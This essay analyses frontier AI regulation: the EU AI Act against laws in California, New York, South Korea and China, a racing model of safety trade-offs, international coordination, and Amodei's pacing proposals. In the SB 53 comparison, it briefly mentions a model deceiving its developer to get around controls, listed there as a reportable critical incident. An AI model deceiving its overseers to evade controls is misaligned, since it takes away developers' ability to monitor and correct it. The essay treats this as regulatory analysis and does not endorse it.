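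The EU's climate policy shows how to limit leakage. Its emissions trading system charges factories in Europe for carbon, so a cement maker could avoid the charge by moving to Turkey and exporting back to Europe. The EU now also charges importers of cement, steel and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. This brings the policy closer to regulating what is sold in Europe rather than what is made there, as the AI Act has done from the start.

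### Does restraint help less careful rivals?

According to the racing argument, one side's restraint can increase danger even if no AI development moves elsewhere. If careful developers slow down, careless ones may reach a powerful technology first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out a simple model of this in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Gan (2026) cites it in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* among the models of why developers in a race may neglect safety.

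In the model, each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows development, so a developer's progress is its capability minus its safety. The developer with the most progress wins the race, and the chance that it avoids disaster equals its level of safety.

Suppose two developers know each other's capability, one leads by 0.4, and neither gains anything if the other wins. The leader can choose a safety level as high as 0.4, but above that the rival could overtake it by skimping on safety. The chance of disaster is therefore 60%. A law requiring a safety level of at least 0.6 has quite different effects depending on which developers it covers.

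| Who must meet the minimum | Who wins | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| Only the leader | Rival | Just under 0.2 | About 80% |
| Both | Leader | 1.0 | About 0% |

If the law covers only the leader, the rival can win with a safety level just below 0.2, and the world becomes more dangerous. This is the strongest form of the racing argument, and it also applies when a company slows down voluntarily. If the law covers both, the rival can no longer win by cutting safety below 0.6, so the leader can raise its safety to 1.0 without losing.

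If the race also includes a European developer that is 0.7 behind a leader with a safety level of 0.4, that developer cannot catch up without the law, even by abandoning safety altogether. A rule that binds only this developer therefore leaves the chance of disaster at 60%. European rules cannot cause a careless rival to win if no European developer was close to winning, so the racing argument is weak against rules on local work in a jurisdiction with few frontier developers. The same rules in the United States would raise a much more serious concern about racing.

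A European market rule can affect the race because it applies to leading developers that sell there. If the leader and its closest rival both sell in Europe and the rule slows them equally, the gap between them stays the same. The rule becomes dangerous if only the leader sells there. Suppose it reduces the leader's progress by 0.1 without making its models safer, and the rival is a Chinese laboratory with no European business. The lead shrinks to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. Even then, the leader can avoid the delay by releasing its model later in Europe, so that European customers wait longer and the race continues as before.

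The model also assumes that any added safety slows development, which is not always true. In Gan's model, a laboratory can take computing power for safety research from its customers rather than from capability research, so new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. In a scenario with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe, doing this early lowers the chance to 51%. The percentages depend on Gan's assumptions, but a rule can reduce a developer's sales without making it lose its lead. The AI Act's duties to evaluate models and secure them against theft probably slow capability research very little, and better security also makes it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing the model.

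## Is the European Union still alone, and should it have waited?

Strictly speaking, the EU was never the only jurisdiction with binding rules for frontier developers. China began regulating generative AI services two years before the AI Act's duties for models applied. California and South Korea followed in January 2026, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. But the EU's regulator can demand access to a model and fine a developer a share of its worldwide turnover, and none of the American laws gives an authority either power.

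### California, New York, South Korea and China

The last column counts from the bill or draft that became the law to the date when its duties apply.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Applies from | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents | 1 January 2026 | 12 |
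| New York: RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | 22 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Companies serving Korean users; safety duties only above 10^26 FLOP | Label generative AI; manage risks of high-impact uses and of the largest models | 22 January 2026 | About 20 |
| China: Interim Measures on generative AI | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Assess security and register certain services; use lawful training data; control content | 15 August 2023 | 4 |
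| EU: AI Act's rules for GPAI models | Providers supplying the EU market, with more duties if a model poses systemic risk | Document models; respect copyright; assess and reduce systemic risk; report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 | 51 |

SB 53 is the closest match to the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. But the AI Act requires developers to reduce the risk, whereas SB 53 mainly requires them to keep the commitments in their own frameworks. California's law is clearer on two points. It covers internal use, and its list of critical incidents includes some near misses, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that reveals a higher risk of catastrophe. Its penalties are much smaller, at up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the European maximum would be about $300 million.

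New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to bring the text closer to California's. The changes removed the prohibition, kept a deadline for reporting incidents that is shorter than California's, and added an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

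South Korea's Act resembles the AI Act more in structure. It has one set of duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical care, hiring and loans, and another for the largest models, and it requires big foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But it bans no practices, its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The 10^26 FLOP threshold would also exempt most of the Claude models released in 2026 from the safety duties. Korea also took longer to legislate than the table suggests, because members of an earlier National Assembly began proposing AI bills in 2020.

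China's Interim Measures took effect quickly largely because they are rules issued by ministries. The regulator published a draft in April 2023, softened it after companies objected that they could not guarantee accurate output, and had the final version in force by August. The measures overlap little with the AI Act, since they mostly concern content, including a duty to uphold "core socialist values", and barely address loss of control or help with weapons. They also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they too leave internal deployment uncovered.

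### Federal law in the United States

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, but on 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives all the reports. The outside auditor goes further than SB 53, which requires no audit. But the accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as telling companies to police themselves. Meta signed it a little over a year after refusing the EU's Code of Practice, which suggests that Meta objects more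 to legal consequences than to writing down its precautions.

Congress is considering bills but has not passed a law. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees had approved eleven AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. Any bill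 that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

Attempts to override state AI laws without replacing them have done no better. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every such move since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's law. For now, a frontier developer in San Francisco is subject to California and EU law, and very soon to New York law, but to no federal AI statute.

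### Copying or resemblance?

If these laws were modelled on EU rules, the EU could claim a *de jure* Brussels effect, in which other governments copy its rules. The independent scholar Graham Greenleaf complains that people use "the Brussels effect" loosely for different things. In *EU AI Act*, he separates legislative emulation from three other routes: EU laws that apply directly to foreign companies, companies that adopt EU rules voluntarily, and international agreements or standards that absorb them. He gives Chile as an example of emulation. Its government sent Congress a bill in 2024 that sorts AI systems by risk, as the AI Act does.

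European officials have data protection in mind as the precedent. Crum says the GDPR inspired California's 2018 privacy statute and Brazil's 2020 one, but he doubts the AI Act will have as many imitators. Much of the Act consists of procedures that depend on European standards bodies and the AI Office, so a country without those institutions can't simply adopt the text. He also points out that the Act contains two competing strategies, one for high-risk uses and one for models. He thinks the outright bans are easier to copy.

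Similar duties are weak evidence of copying, since developers' own safety frameworks came first. Shared wording is better evidence, and SB 53 contains some. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". Those two phrases appeared in the European Parliament's position of June 2023. The negotiators later dropped the term "foundation model" from the AI Act and wrote a different definition, so California seems to have borrowed from a European draft that the EU itself abandoned. (Stanford researchers coined the term in 2021, but their definition did not include these phrases.)

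California and South Korea both chose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order, rather than the AI Act's 10^25. Governor Hochul announced that New York was building on California's framework. At least inside the United States, then, legislators have copied California's rules for frontier models more closely than the EU's. South Korea probably borrowed its law's basic structure from the EU, but the earliest Korean bills are older than the Commission's proposal, so some of the similarity may be coincidence.

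### Acting first or acting together

A government that acts first learns how its rules work and gives others a text to borrow from, but its rules may fit badly and other governments may punish it. If it waits to act with others, developers have fewer places to go to avoid the rules, and the argument that regulating means falling behind in a race becomes much weaker. However, the group can't act until its slowest member is ready.

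How much the slowest party costs depends on how many have to agree. Suppose five governments would each need two years on average to adopt a rule, and that their times are independent and exponentially distributed. On average, the quickest is then ready after

2 × 1/5 = 0.4 years,

and the slowest after

2 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 4.6 years.

An agreement that takes effect once any three have joined needs only 2 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3) ≈ 1.6 years. This is why many treaties take effect once a minimum number of members have joined. Such a rule is less useful for frontier AI, because the three quickest governments may not include the United States or China, where nearly all the developers are. An agreement that must include a particular government will never take effect if that government never agrees.

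The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the nearest real example. The Council, which has 46 member states and is separate from the EU, set up a committee in September 2019 to study whether a treaty was feasible. Negotiations began in 2022, ministers adopted the text in May 2024, and it opened for signature that September, five years after the committee was set up. The negotiations were shorter than those on the AI Act, at about two years, because the drafters agreed on less. The convention states general principles and leaves each government to choose how to apply them to private companies. It also needed five ratifications before it could bind anybody.

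Bank regulation shows the risk of waiting for other jurisdictions once a rule exists. The EU planned to apply new international rules on banks' trading risks in January 2025. It postponed them twice, to January 2027, because the United States had not adopted its own version and European banks feared a disadvantage.

Retaliation has been a real risk. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December the US Trade Representative named European firms that could face restrictions in return, including Mistral, and the State Department barred the former commissioner Thierry Breton from entering the country. Crum lists American pressure, and similar signals from European companies and politicians, among the reasons the Commission considered pausing the AI Act in 2025. But most of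 these threats concerned the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and digital taxes, so the EU would have faced them even without an AI Act. The Omnibus also did not change the duties on models with systemic risk.

The EU was probably right not to wait before regulating models. If it had waited for a US federal law, it would still have no law of its own. If it had waited for California's and then taken its usual time, the Commission would have had no power to demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic this autumn. The EU might have copied a better threshold by waiting, but the Commission can change the threshold without a new statute. The case for waiting is much stronger for the high-risk rules, which have been postponed and have not yet bound any company. By postponing them, the EU has in effect waited, but it had already suffered the political consequences of going first.

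### The search for a global agreement

Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact since the US midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opportunity to discuss global governance with Congress, though she expects it to take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

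The election may help less than Brussels hopes. Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto bills, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. His administration's position has also been consistent. At the UN General Assembly in September, twenty countries called jointly for stronger oversight of AI while the United States rejected regulation, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and the UK declined to sign a much milder statement that China and every EU member state supported.

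Canada has proposed an international "technology stability board", which might not need a treaty. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, told G7 colleagues on 22 September that the board should evaluate models before their release. Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it with the Financial Stability Board, as The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports. On 3 December Solomon was still arguing that governments must set something up very quickly, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026).

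The Financial Stability Board is a good comparison for speed. G20 leaders created it in April 2009, about half a year after Lehman Brothers collapsed, by enlarging an existing forum. They could move this quickly partly because the board cannot make binding rules. It coordinates national regulators, who have their own legal powers over banks.

An AI board would have fewer such regulators to coordinate. To test a model before release, it would need an authority that can make the developer hand it over. SB 53 gives no authority that power, the British institute relies on goodwill, and how far the AI Act applies before a model goes on the market is disputed. Unless its members pass laws granting that power, the board would depend on developers' consent. Legislating first and coordinating internationally are therefore less opposed than they seem, because a board needs members that have already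 legislated.

### Amodei's proposals for pacing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to regulate the speed of AI development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he illustrates the pacing problem by likening political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, he called for a slower pace and proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

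Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, objects that the essay never mentions Europe, where much of what it proposes was already binding. The objection is fair for testing, security and incident reports. But the AI Act doesn't give evaluators a place inside the company or limit how fast a developer may improve its models.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further and outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier generally. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal deployments that pose an unacceptable risk.

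Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. In the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he calls this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also observe a 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

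In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small presumably mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so the delayed run can start with better methods. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to one model after another. If a developer kept to 14 days throughout the coming acceleration, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A period of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions,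 from a model whose assumptions few people share in full, so the comparison between measures is more informative than any single figure.

Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about legislating alone. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The United States could therefore adopt his waiting period of two to five months by itself and still be ahead, but it would fall behind if it adopted Lifland's slowdown by itself. Their disagreement is mostly over how much time safety research needs, which nobody knows.

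Europe could do little about a waiting period either way, because it restricts what a company does with a model internally, where the AI Act's reach is weakest.

### Several regimes that learn from one another

Crum thinks the question of who leads is badly framed. He prefers *experimentalist governance*, a theory by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin in which several jurisdictions face the same problem and none knows the best answer. The jurisdictions agree on broad goals, try different rules, watch one another's results and copy what works. Where circumstances differ, the rules may stay different. On this view, the EU did well to act early even if nobody adopts its statute, because others can learn from its mistakes.

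So far, jurisdictions have copied each other's laws more than they have learned from the results. New York adopted California's approach before SB 53 took effect, so it could not have been responding to results. Copying California also made New York's law weaker than the version its legislature had passed. To learn from each other, regulators need evidence they can compare, which is only beginning to appear. From 2027, California must publish an anonymised annual summary of incident reports and review each year whether its definitions still fit.

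The usual objection to having several regimes is that their duties conflict. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want uniform national standards to avoid a "patchwork" of state laws. Amodei, whose company has to comply with all of them, argues instead that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz agrees for frontier models but would accept federal law overriding state law on matters such as content labels and deepfakes.

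Most of the differences create duplicate work rather than conflicting obligations. Suppose a developer discovers a serious incident on Monday at noon. New York's law gives it until Thursday at noon and California's normally gives it fifteen days, while the AI Act requires a report without undue delay. A developer that sends a full report to all three regulators by Thursday at noon will usually comply with all three laws. It still has to check three definitions of an incident and fill in three forms, which is a nuisance but a serious burden only for a company without a legal department.

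Two governments' rules truly conflict when one forbids what the other demands, and that nearly happened this year. The American order of 12 June barred foreign nationals, including the AI Office's testers, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the order had still been in force when the Commission's powers began on 2 August, and the Commission had demanded access, Anthropic could not have obeyed both governments. Neither law has a rule for which should yield. SB 53 offers a partial model, because it allows California to accept reports made under an equivalent federal law in place of those it requires, but it makes no such provision for reports to Brussels.
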